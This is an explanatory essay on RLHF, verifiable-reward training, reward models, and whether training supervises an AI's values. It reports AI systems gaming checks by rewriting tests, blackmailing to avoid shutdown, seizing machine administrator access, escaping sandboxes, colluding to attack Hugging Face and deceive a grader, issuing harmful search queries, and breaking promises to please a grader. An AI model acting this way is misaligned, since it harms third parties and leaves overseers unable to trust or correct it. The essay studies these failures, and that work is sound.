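# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the supervision of an AI system's values

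## How language models are trained, and what supervising values would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Raters pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the method to modern neural networks in 2017, and by ChatGPT's release in 2022 it was the central step in turning a language model into an assistant.

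Much of the training that developers have added since then works differently. In task-completion training, the reward depends on whether the model finished a task, usually as judged by an automatic check, such as running a program's tests or comparing an answer to a key. This reward doesn't measure whether the model's methods were acceptable or whether they could harm anyone. Many developers also train on human preferences, which may already fill this gap, or values may need a separate training signal. Deciding between these possibilities requires some knowledge of how training works and a definition of "supervising values" precise enough to test.

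### The stages of training

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the model starts from random parameters and predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and each error shifts the parameters slightly towards a better guess. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, documents a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, then on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully chosen material that included long documents and records of AI agents at work. Pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and uses most of the computing power. A pretrained model continues the text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or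 with five more questions, since the web contains both patterns.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same objective as pretraining but different text. Developers collect prompts together with good responses, and the model learns to predict the responses. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the ChatGPT-era recipe used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly written by other models. The method only works when some person or model can already produce a good response.

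Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score responses. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and the reward is the score that training tries to increase. The policy produces an output, a scorer assigns the reward, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert illustrates the loop with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many trials it settles on heating when the room is cold, because that earned more reward. For a language model, the goal is to maximise E[r(x, y)], the average reward r over prompts x from a training set and outputs y that the policy generates for them.

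Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a programming problem and three pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 0.375. One common kind of update raises the probability of each passing attempt in proportion to 0.625, its margin over the average, and lowers the probability of each failing attempt in proportion to 0.375. The update depends on the attempts' behavior only through the reward, so if one of the three passing attempts also deleted a colleague's files, it would be reinforced as strongly as the other two.

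In RLHF for language models, an episode usually consists of one prompt and one response, and the reward applies to the response as a whole. In an agentic task, the model takes many steps with tools, and a single score at the end may be the only reward for hundreds of actions.

Developers have rearranged these stages several times. For InstructGPT, the model that set the early pattern, OpenAI started with demonstrations, then fitted a reward model, then used it for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, was trained first on demonstrations, then with large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then by fine-tuning on the best outputs of that stage, and finally with a second round of reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, finds that laboratories follow the same basic order, imitation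 and then reinforcement, and notes that at the frontier "the line is really a loop", with each round producing training material for the next.

Several recipes from 2026 instead train specialists and then combine their abilities in one model. The K2 Team trained five separate specialists from one pretrained model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following (including when to abstain from answering). Each worked in an environment such as a sandbox or a search engine while a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five sets of parameters into one model in a few minutes and repaired the remaining weaknesses with a last round of demonstrations. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes training a model for scientific work with demonstrations first, then general and specialist reinforcement learning in parallel, then distillation, in which a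 single model learns to reproduce what the specialists can do.

The role of human preferences in training has changed. InstructGPT's training ended with them, while DeepSeek-R1's final stage combines them with automatic checks. In outlining its flagship model's training, the K2 Team mentions verifiers but no reward model fitted to human comparisons, and it discusses safety as an evaluation after training. It is hard to know how closely the leading closed models resemble any of these, because their developers have not published their full training methods.

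### Where RLHF came from

Reinforcement learning had its early successes on tasks where someone could write down the reward, such as video games that keep score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses goals that are hard to specify this way. It is unclear, for example, how to define a clean table or a properly scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough formula may satisfy it without doing what the person wanted. People can demonstrate some tasks instead, but they can't do so when the robot has many joints and a body very unlike ours, though they can still recognise the result they want.

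Their best-known example is teaching Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. At intervals the program showed a person two clips, each a second or two long, and the person picked the better one. The program fitted a reward model to these choices, trained the robot's policy on that model's predictions, and showed the person new clips as the behaviour changed. After 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that its staff also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, using quantities such as backward roll and height, and got a less elegant flip.

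The reward model was meant to save human labour. During that hour of human feedback, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, far more than anyone could have rated directly. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

The 2017 texts describe ambitious aims for the method but only modest progress towards them. Christiano and colleagues connected the method to the worry that AI systems pursue objectives at odds with "our values", and hoped that powerful systems would one day work "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". OpenAI called such techniques a step towards safe AI, but admitted that the results could be no better than the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like.

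Christiano (2023) explains the reasoning at more length in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people to rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it towards highly rated actions. He expected this simple version to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate, and because a system might behave well until it could do damage too fast for anyone to correct. But most researchers before 2017 dismissed the approach because human ratings were expensive, and so took little interest in these deeper difficulties. He argued that getting RLHF to work would remove the objection about expense and give people something real to improve on. He also warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment by default.

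Christiano's critics replied that RLHF made AI more profitable and hid misbehaviour under a pleasant surface. He answered that researchers can still train models without it, or with deliberately weak overseers, and that RLHF makes realistic failures easier to produce and study. Some safety researchers also favoured RLHF because they saw human judgment as a better foundation than fully automated rewards, such as winning games or proving theorems, and wanted to draw laboratories away from those rewards. The growth of task-completion training has since pushed laboratories toward them.

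Some defenders of RLHF go further than Christiano and say it was never meant to settle a model's values, only to get useful behaviour out of models while the harder problems were left for later. Current practice fits this description fairly well. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work on the method mostly aims to raise performance on specific skills and seldom measures how well a model matches specific values. If the defenders are right, RLHF can't be criticised for leaving values unsettled, but a developer would be wrong to assume that a model's values are settled because it has been through RLHF.

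### What counts as value supervision

From here on, value supervision means a training signal that scores whether the task was done and also scores how the result was reached and whom it affects, against a standard of good conduct. Value supervision is explicit when developers write that standard down as principles, traits or rules before anyone scores an output. Al Nahian, Frazier and Harrison (2021) described an early design close to this in *Training Value-aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using A Normative Prior*. They argued that an agent whose only feedback is task performance can break social norms or cause harm, and gave their agent two rewards, one for the task and one for normative behaviour.

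Both halves of the definition matter in practice. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models, Anthropic identified recurring "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. A score for conduct would have to account for both the act of planting malicious code and the strangers who might install it.

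Under this definition, RLHF supervises values to the extent that the model's conduct is visible in its outputs and affects which output the rater chooses. A rater who prefers an honest answer to a slicker one is supervising values, regardless of the rating instructions. But if raters see only a finished report, they can hardly supervise the model's conduct in the steps that produced it.

A model can know what people value without acting on it. A pretrained model has learned from law, ethics, advice columns and novels, and can usually tell decent acts from bad ones. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested whether such knowledge governs action. Twelve models carried out multi-step tasks, each with a performance target. In some versions the instructions demanded the outcome, and in others the target only created pressure. Rates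 of ethical, legal or safety violations ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most models were at 25% or above. When asked later, models often judged their own conduct unethical. These judgments do not prove that the models considered the ethics while acting, but they do show that the violations did not come from missing knowledge.

Satisfying the user is also too narrow a standard. A landlord might ask for a letter that will scare a tenant into leaving before the lease is up. The landlord will be happier with a more frightening letter, and the tenant has no part in rating it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists this kind of failure as "sycophantic compliance", in which an agent carries out a harmful request to please the person who made it. A standard of good conduct gives a good deal of weight to the user's wishes and some to other people's interests.

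Training a model to refuse harmful requests is also not enough, because it deals with requests that are bad on their face. In much agentic work, the request is ordinary and the harm lies in a method the model picks along the way, so the model has nothing to refuse at the outset. Li notes that existing benchmarks for agents mostly measured either refusal of explicitly harmful instructions or success at the task, which leaves these cases unexamined. A model could do well on both measures and still falsify a record to meet a target.

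### Four tests for a training signal

Any signal that developers might rely on to supervise values, human comparisons included, has to meet four conditions.

A comparison records which output a rater chose but not why, so the reward model has to infer a standard from many choices and may infer a poor one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Anthropic. The researchers were trying to stop models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model might, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first selected training examples using scores from the preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that the company used for RLHF. This worked less well than having a language model check that the assistant had behaved properly. The researchers believe the preference model they used then was a poor judge of good conduct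 in such settings.

**Does it cover the situations in which the model acts?** The great majority of the data Anthropic used to train its Claude 4 models to be helpful, honest and harmless consisted of conversations without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had actively rewarded the blackmail, and concluded that a gap in coverage was largely responsible. The conversational data had been sufficient while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models acted through tools.

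**Does it outweigh competing rewards?** Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success, and a forbidden shortcut raises the success rate from 40% to 90%. The shortcut adds 0.5 to the average reward. If a value scorer catches one violation in five and subtracts 1 each time, the expected penalty is only 0.2, so training will favour the shortcut. The penalty would have to exceed 2.5 per caught violation to make honesty the better-rewarded choice. A larger or more reliable task reward can outweigh a sound standard in this way. A long stretch of later task training can also erode what the model learned earlier, but this is not inevitable. Kutasov and colleagues found that their gains in conduct persisted through later reinforcement learning.

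No developer can train a model on every situation it will meet once deployed, so what it learns has to carry over to new ones. Anthropic's first remedy for blackmail in testing was to train on invented dilemmas that closely resembled the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Broader training can partly make up for a signal that generalises badly, but it has to include nearly every kind of situation, far more than a signal that generalises well would need. As the Sonnet 4.5 result shows, a developer who trains on situations close to the test can no longer use that test to tell how well the signal generalises.

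## What task-completion training rewards and what it leaves out

The standard form of task-completion training for language models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It uses the same loop as RLHF, but a checking function replaces the reward model. Lambert, who was on the team that coined the term in 2024, gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model works through the problem and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short program then compares the boxed answer with 77. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

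Lambert's team first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. They chose a broader name because many tasks have no single right answer to compare with. Programmers can write a correct Fibonacci function in dozens of ways, so the check runs the model's code on a few inputs and compares the outputs with known values. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. Some developers give partial credit for the fraction of tests passed.

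When every reward is 1 or 0, the average reward is the share of attempts that pass, so training maximises the probability of passing. Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This slows the loss of the starting model's behaviours, but it applies equally to a new proof technique and a new way of cheating.

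Verifiable rewards have advantages over learned ones. A reward model scores clarity, completeness and helpfulness, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. Lambert considers direct checks in mathematics and code robust enough that most developers do without a reward model there. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were the first models to succeed with this training, and the rest of the industry soon followed, though reasoning models still go through a good deal of RLHF. A training run can return to the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, until behaviour that rarely passed the check at first becomes dependable, whether or not developers intended it.

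In an agentic task, this scheme extends over many steps. The agent reads files, runs commands and responds to the results, perhaps for hours. A program then checks some part of the final state, such as whether a test suite passes. Two runs with the same result on that check earn the same reward, whatever else they did. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular algorithm, compares several attempts at one task and gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so training on a successful attempt makes any reckless step in it more likely, along with the step that solved the problem.

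### One bug and three ways to pass

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a function that miscounts the days in leap years, and gives a reward of 1 if the project's tests pass at the end. Out of ten attempts, four fix the function properly. One rewrites the failing test so that it accepts the wrong answer. Another fixes the function but also deletes a colleague's unfinished file. The other four fail.

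| What the agent did | Attempts out of ten | Reward | Share once every attempt passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug | 4 | 1 | 4 in 6 |
| Rewrote the test | 1 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| Fixed the bug and deleted a colleague's file | 1 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| Failed | 4 | 0 | none |

Training reinforces all six passing attempts equally. The last column shows the shares that result if training makes the three passing behaviours more frequent by the same factor until the failures disappear. The pass rate rises from 60% to 100%, but the share of attempts that the colleague or the developer would object to also rises, from a fifth to a third.

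A task reward encourages a harmful habit only when the habit helps with the task. Over many attempts, the net effect of training on a habit depends on how much more often the agent succeeds with it than without it. If an agent deletes files equally often in passing and failing attempts, the updates for and against deletion cancel out. But if a colleague's file is breaking the build, deleting it helps the tests pass, and training will make deletion more common.

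Cheats also make up a larger share of rewarded attempts as tasks get harder. Suppose that in a hundred attempts, an honest fix works once and rewriting the test works four times. Then four-fifths of the rewarded attempts are cheats, and if no honest solution exists, all of them are cheats.

The two bad attempts need different remedies. Rewriting the test is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Developers can stop it with a better check, such as restoring the original tests before grading. A better test of the leap-year function would not catch the deletion of a colleague's work, because the agent did fix the function. To penalise the deletion, someone has to decide that the colleague's work matters and score how the agent treats it, which is value supervision.

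### Search agents trained on harmless questions

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model's conduct can deteriorate even without cheating. The Oxford-led team started with models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests, using three sizes of Qwen-2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. They trained these models to use a search tool to answer factual questions from two public datasets of ordinary trivia and research questions. The reward had two parts, one for matching the correct answer exactly and one for laying out the reasoning, searches and answer in the expected format. The team trained each model with two algorithms, GRPO and the older PPO, and with two search sources, a copy of Wikipedia and the web.

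They then gave the models harmful requests from four existing benchmarks, covering topics such as cybercrime and fake news. A separate language model scored each response for refusal and safety, and also scored every search query. Its query scores closely tracked human ratings on a sample of 100 requests.

Under ordinary conditions, the training seemed to have done little damage. The Qwen models' refusal score was 91.8% before training and 92.5% after. When asked how to launder money, a trained model would decline and instead search for the legal consequences of money laundering. The Llama model was less reassuring even under these conditions. It refused as firmly as before, but when it had web access it still sent out harmful queries in 57.1% of cases.

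The damage became obvious when the researchers used a short prompt to make the models search before they could refuse. The safety of their queries fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama, compared with the same models before training. In the money-laundering example, the original model made one safe search and stopped, while the trained model made three harmful searches, each about a different stage of the crime. GRPO did more harm than PPO on average. Yang and colleagues think this may be because GRPO credits every token in a successful attempt.

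Over 200 steps of training, the models' accuracy on trivia rose while the safety of their searches under the prompt fell. The researchers' explanation is that this training conflicted with the earlier instruction tuning. Refusal training had taught the models to reword a harmful request into something else, but the later training rewarded queries that closely mirrored the question, because those tend to find the answer.

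The team also averaged a model's internal activations at the moment it began harmful queries, did the same for harmless queries, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave a direction in the model's activation space from harmless to harmful. Shifting the original models' activations along such directions changed their queries, and the best setting raised Qwen's query safety score from 36.1 to 64.5. By the end of the search training, the models' activations lay about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as they had at the start. In Qwen, the direction was almost unrelated to the one that governs refusal, which helps to explain how refusal scores could stay high while search queries became less safe.

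Yang and colleagues undid most of this by adding a conduct signal to the reward. They subtracted a penalty whenever a query's activations leaned in the harmful direction. This restored safety to its original level with little loss of accuracy, even though the training questions were still all harmless. A penalty along a random direction had no effect. Training on harmful requests with the penalty but no task reward produced models that stopped searching or sent meaningless queries. The two signals worked together in this case, but the team tested the repaired models only with the same kind of prompt that had exposed the problem.

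The experiment was also limited in that each configuration ran once, the harmful requests were single sentences, and search was the only tool. A company might add safety training after this stage. But a faulty reward is unlikely to explain the result, because the reward measured whether the models answered harmless questions correctly, and they got better at doing so.

### The Hugging Face incident

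In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately in sealed environments, but many of them reached the internet, coordinated with one another and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to try to get passing scores on their tasks.

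For its technical report that August, OpenAI reviewed the reinforcement learning runs behind the models and found earlier versions of the same conduct. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. The agent exploited a flaw in the setup to get the hidden library and copied it into its submission. Like the coding agent that rewrites the test, it earned a positive reward without doing the intended work.

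Another agent was told to publish a post with a particular "updated" time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself administrator control of the machine and used that to change the time. It too received a positive reward. The objection is that the agent seized control of the machine, and a stricter check of the result would not have caught this because the result matched the instruction exactly.

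OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning to see how common such behaviour was. Models cheated increasingly often over the runs that contributed to the incident, though mostly by looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. They also increasingly probed infrastructure outside the task during part of one run. Agents sent one another unauthorised messages about as often as before, but the more serious kind, such as those passing data, increased sharply. OpenAI attributes this to models learning to collaborate through an official tool and then doing the same through unapproved channels.

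These trends fit the leap-year example, where any behaviour that accompanies success becomes more common. They don't establish the cause, because OpenAI has no comparison run in which the same behaviour went unrewarded. The trends may also arise because a more capable model finds more opportunities for the behaviour.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that studies the risks of AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened in July. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It came out on the same day as OpenAI's report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand. The agreed scope excluded how training led to the behaviour, so the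 claims about rewarded cheating come only from OpenAI, although a company would be unlikely to invent such claims about itself.

By METR's count, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Under their instructions, only the specified flaw would count. In their reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because it might help the group find a way to cheat. The models were therefore not just following orders. Their behaviour also matches Li's earlier finding that models can recognise conduct as wrong and engage in it anyway.

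Early on, the agents worked out how to produce the secret codes that served as proof of success, and they could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify codes obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up any such grader. METR found that much of the agents' later activity, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an effort to understand or fool the grader they had imagined.

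METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warns that this model made mistakes and tended to judge the agents charitably. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it trained the research model, so it is unclear how much safety training, if any, the task rewards had to overcome.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Agents that go to such lengths over a grader that doesn't exist are acting on their beliefs about what earns reward. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI had been working on a way to measure this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader will reward. The grader could be an automatic check, a reward model or a monitor.

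Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model may have learned the narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeker may behave impeccably for as long as it expects good behaviour to earn a high score. During that time, it is indistinguishable from a model that cares about the developer's intentions. The two differ only when the reward-seeker believes that the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants.

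The researchers created that situation artificially. They took two copies of a model and trained each on a collection of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. One collection described a grader that rewards a certain coding style, f, and a developer or user who prefers the opposite style. The other collection reversed these preferences. The measure is then

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when the grader wants the opposite).

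A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. Merely mentioning a coding style in documents may make the model use it more, so the team used two copies and a subtraction designed to remove that effect. They chose documents over a plain statement in the prompt because a capable model may suspect that a strange claim in a prompt is a test.

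They applied the method to snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken during a training run that focused on capabilities and came before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gap stayed fairly flat when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, so the models weren't becoming more obedient to everyone.

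A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap from 16 points to 78. Without any of the documents, the late snapshot broke its promise about as often as it did when they described a grader that rewards finishing the task.

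Training that directly encouraged cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack, and its average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 in the ordinary model. A reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less.

Because safety training was absent, the o3 results show what a large amount of task-focused reinforcement learning can do, but not what a released model is like after every stage of training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, cites related evidence from a later model. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, but a model can be aware of a grader without being willing to serve it.

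The 9% figure is encouraging for supervising values. The late snapshot mostly kept its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a signal for good conduct can have a strong effect. But a reward-seeker may treat such a signal as information about the grader, and stop behaving well when it thinks no one is scoring its conduct. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding more training situations may not solve this, because a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly gets full marks in the new situations too.

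### Whether task success becomes the goal

Some forecasters had predicted that the way agents are trained would cause trouble of this kind. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about a fictional AI company, suggests that training gives a model "drives" towards whatever helps it complete tasks. An agent that understands its task is more likely to finish it, so training instils a drive to understand tasks. In the same way, a model could develop drives to be effective, to gain knowledge and to present its results flatteringly.

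Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, applied this reasoning to the events of July in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Because early language models mostly imitated human writing, many people dismissed the old fear of a machine that pursues a goal without regard for anything else. Alexander argues that the danger had only been postponed. Companies wanted agents, so they added training on coding, hacking and games, which rewards success and so instils goals based on success. He expects such goals at several levels: finishing the current task, repeating actions that worked in the past, and gaining abilities useful for tasks in general. His example of the second is GPT-5.1, which quietly used a calculator tool to add 1 and 1 in about 5% of unrelated conversations, apparently because training had somehow rewarded using it.

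*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the forecast, sets out the mechanism more carefully. If a model aims at anything other than reward, it will sometimes earn less reward in training as a result, and each time this happens, training pushes it towards caring about reward itself. But Kokotajlo also gives reasons for doubt. With good graders, this might rarely happen. People, who also learn from rewards, rarely end up pursuing reward for its own sake. And the goals that developers intend would themselves earn high rewards in training, so a model might well learn those. Kokotajlo says he and his colleagues are extremely uncertain. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goal in their story.

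The o3 snapshots support the argument best, because the grader's influence grew during training and outweighed an explicit promise. The incident adds a case from outside an experiment, in which hundreds of agents put a passing score ahead of their instructions and the interests of a company that had nothing to do with the test.

Other details fit less well. To get information for the group, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores. An agent that cared only about its own task would not do that, although several of those recruited already believed they had forfeited their scores. METR's report mentions training to collaborate as another possible influence. The behaviour also depended heavily on context. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and standing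 instructions that customers get. A fixed goal of succeeding by any means should be harder to switch off. The Oxford models seem to have learned to mirror the question, which doesn't require a goal. The evidence supports a strong, trained tendency to do whatever seems to score well, but it doesn't yet show that a model has a single lasting goal in every setting.

A more mundane reading is that the environments were at fault, not the reward, and that developers should fix them. Alexander acknowledges that OpenAI may have botched its test setup. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that agents in training probed their surroundings most when the tools they needed were missing or broken. In May, for example, one agent received a spreadsheet task that depended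 on online files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break through to the internet to get them. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible.

Quality control can prevent much reward hacking. OpenAI has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, but it acknowledges that in very large training runs it is difficult to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. Even perfect inspection would require a rule for what counts as cheating, and OpenAI concedes that this rule is hard to define because users often want the model to find hidden shortcuts. For example, looking up a published answer is legitimate research in some tasks but cheating in others. A developer needs a standard of conduct to tell the difference, and applying that standard makes quality control a form of value supervision.

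The Oxford study is the clearest evidence that cleaner tasks would not be enough, since its questions were harmless and its models never had to cheat. Better training environments also can't prevent an agent from encountering broken tasks after deployment. Users will ask for reports based on files that no longer exist, and for fixes to software that they have no permission to change. The agent then needs to stop and report that it can't finish, but a reward that depends only on completion gives an honest report of failure a score of 0.

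## Turning human comparisons into a reward model

A person reading two reports from an agent can prefer an honest account of failure to a false claim of success. RLHF turns choices like this into a reward. In its first half, developers choose prompts, sample several answers to each, instruct raters, record which answers the raters prefer, and fit a reward model to those choices. Each of these steps limits what the reward model can learn about good conduct.

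Much of what outsiders know about these steps comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documents that work in unusual detail, including the raters' screening test and the forms they filled in.

### Prompts and answers

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who typed them into a web page for trying out earlier versions of the model. The team removed near-duplicates and personal information, and took no more than 200 prompts from any one user. Raters wrote the rest. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. Nearly half asked the model to write something, such as a short story, and half were no longer than 64 tokens. About 7% involved sensitive content, and about 1% asked for a moral judgment. Each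 prompt called for a single written reply, so raters never saw a model carry out an agentic task.

Other developers had raters make up prompts as they went. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of public documents on six model families from five companies, found this approach at Anthropic in 2022 and at Meta for Llama 2 in 2023. To gather data on harm, Anthropic asked raters to provoke harmful answers and then pick the more harmful of two. The resulting data covers situations that ordinary customers seldom create.

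The InstructGPT team sampled between four and nine answers for each prompt. Most came from the model trained on demonstrations, and some came from versions that had been through reinforcement learning. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert explains that developers want answers from the model in training or a closely related one because models differ in their writing habits, and comparisons are most useful when they cover the habits that training will reward or discourage.

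Raters can only compare the answers they are shown. If none of nine answers warns the user about a danger, raters cannot express a preference for a warning by ranking them. Meta reduced this problem for Llama 3 by letting raters edit the winning answer and ranking the edited version above the original.

### The raters and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive texts, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for roughly 75% agreement, so their own judgment influenced the data before anyone had ranked an answer for training. Nineteen raters later answered a voluntary survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The largest national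 groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%.

Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking outputs for the training data. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They left that for later work, reasoning that the acceptable level of risk differs between applications and that the model might also start refusing innocent requests. The finished models usually did what the user asked even if it could cause harm, which the researchers considered perhaps the models' greatest limitation. One would expect this behavior after training on rankings that put the user's wishes ahead of harm to others.

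The instructions for the final evaluations were more demanding. Harm included physical, psychological and social harm to people, as well as damage to property, the environment and important institutions. Raters could prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

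Even careful raters had little basis for judging an answer's consequences, because they didn't know how it would be used. Early in the project, OpenAI asked them whether each output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation.

Companies have differed in how much guidance they give raters. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant in its 2022 project, hoping to capture the wisdom of the crowd. Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately so that it could write specific guidelines for each.

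### Why people compare answers instead of marking them

Comparing answers avoids a problem with asking raters to mark each one and training the reward model to predict the marks, because people use scales differently. A strict rater might give two answers 3 and 5 out of 7, while a generous one gives them 5 and 7. The two raters agree on which answer is better, but an answer's average mark will depend on who read it.

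Comparisons also spare people from defining a good result or producing one themselves, as with the simulated robot's backflip. Meta chose two-way comparisons for Llama 2 for the more practical reason that they let it collect a wider variety of prompts.

InstructGPT's raters first scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group. Then they ranked all the answers to the prompt from best to worst, with ties allowed. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The whole training set contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the team discarded ties. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one rater each.

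### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, starts from its basic assumption, which is that every item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, gives

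P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

The reward model's job is to supply r. Developers usually build it from a language model, replacing the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number once the model has read the prompt and the whole answer. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. OpenAI also tried 175 billion, but training was less stable. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of

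loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer),

where log is the natural logarithm.

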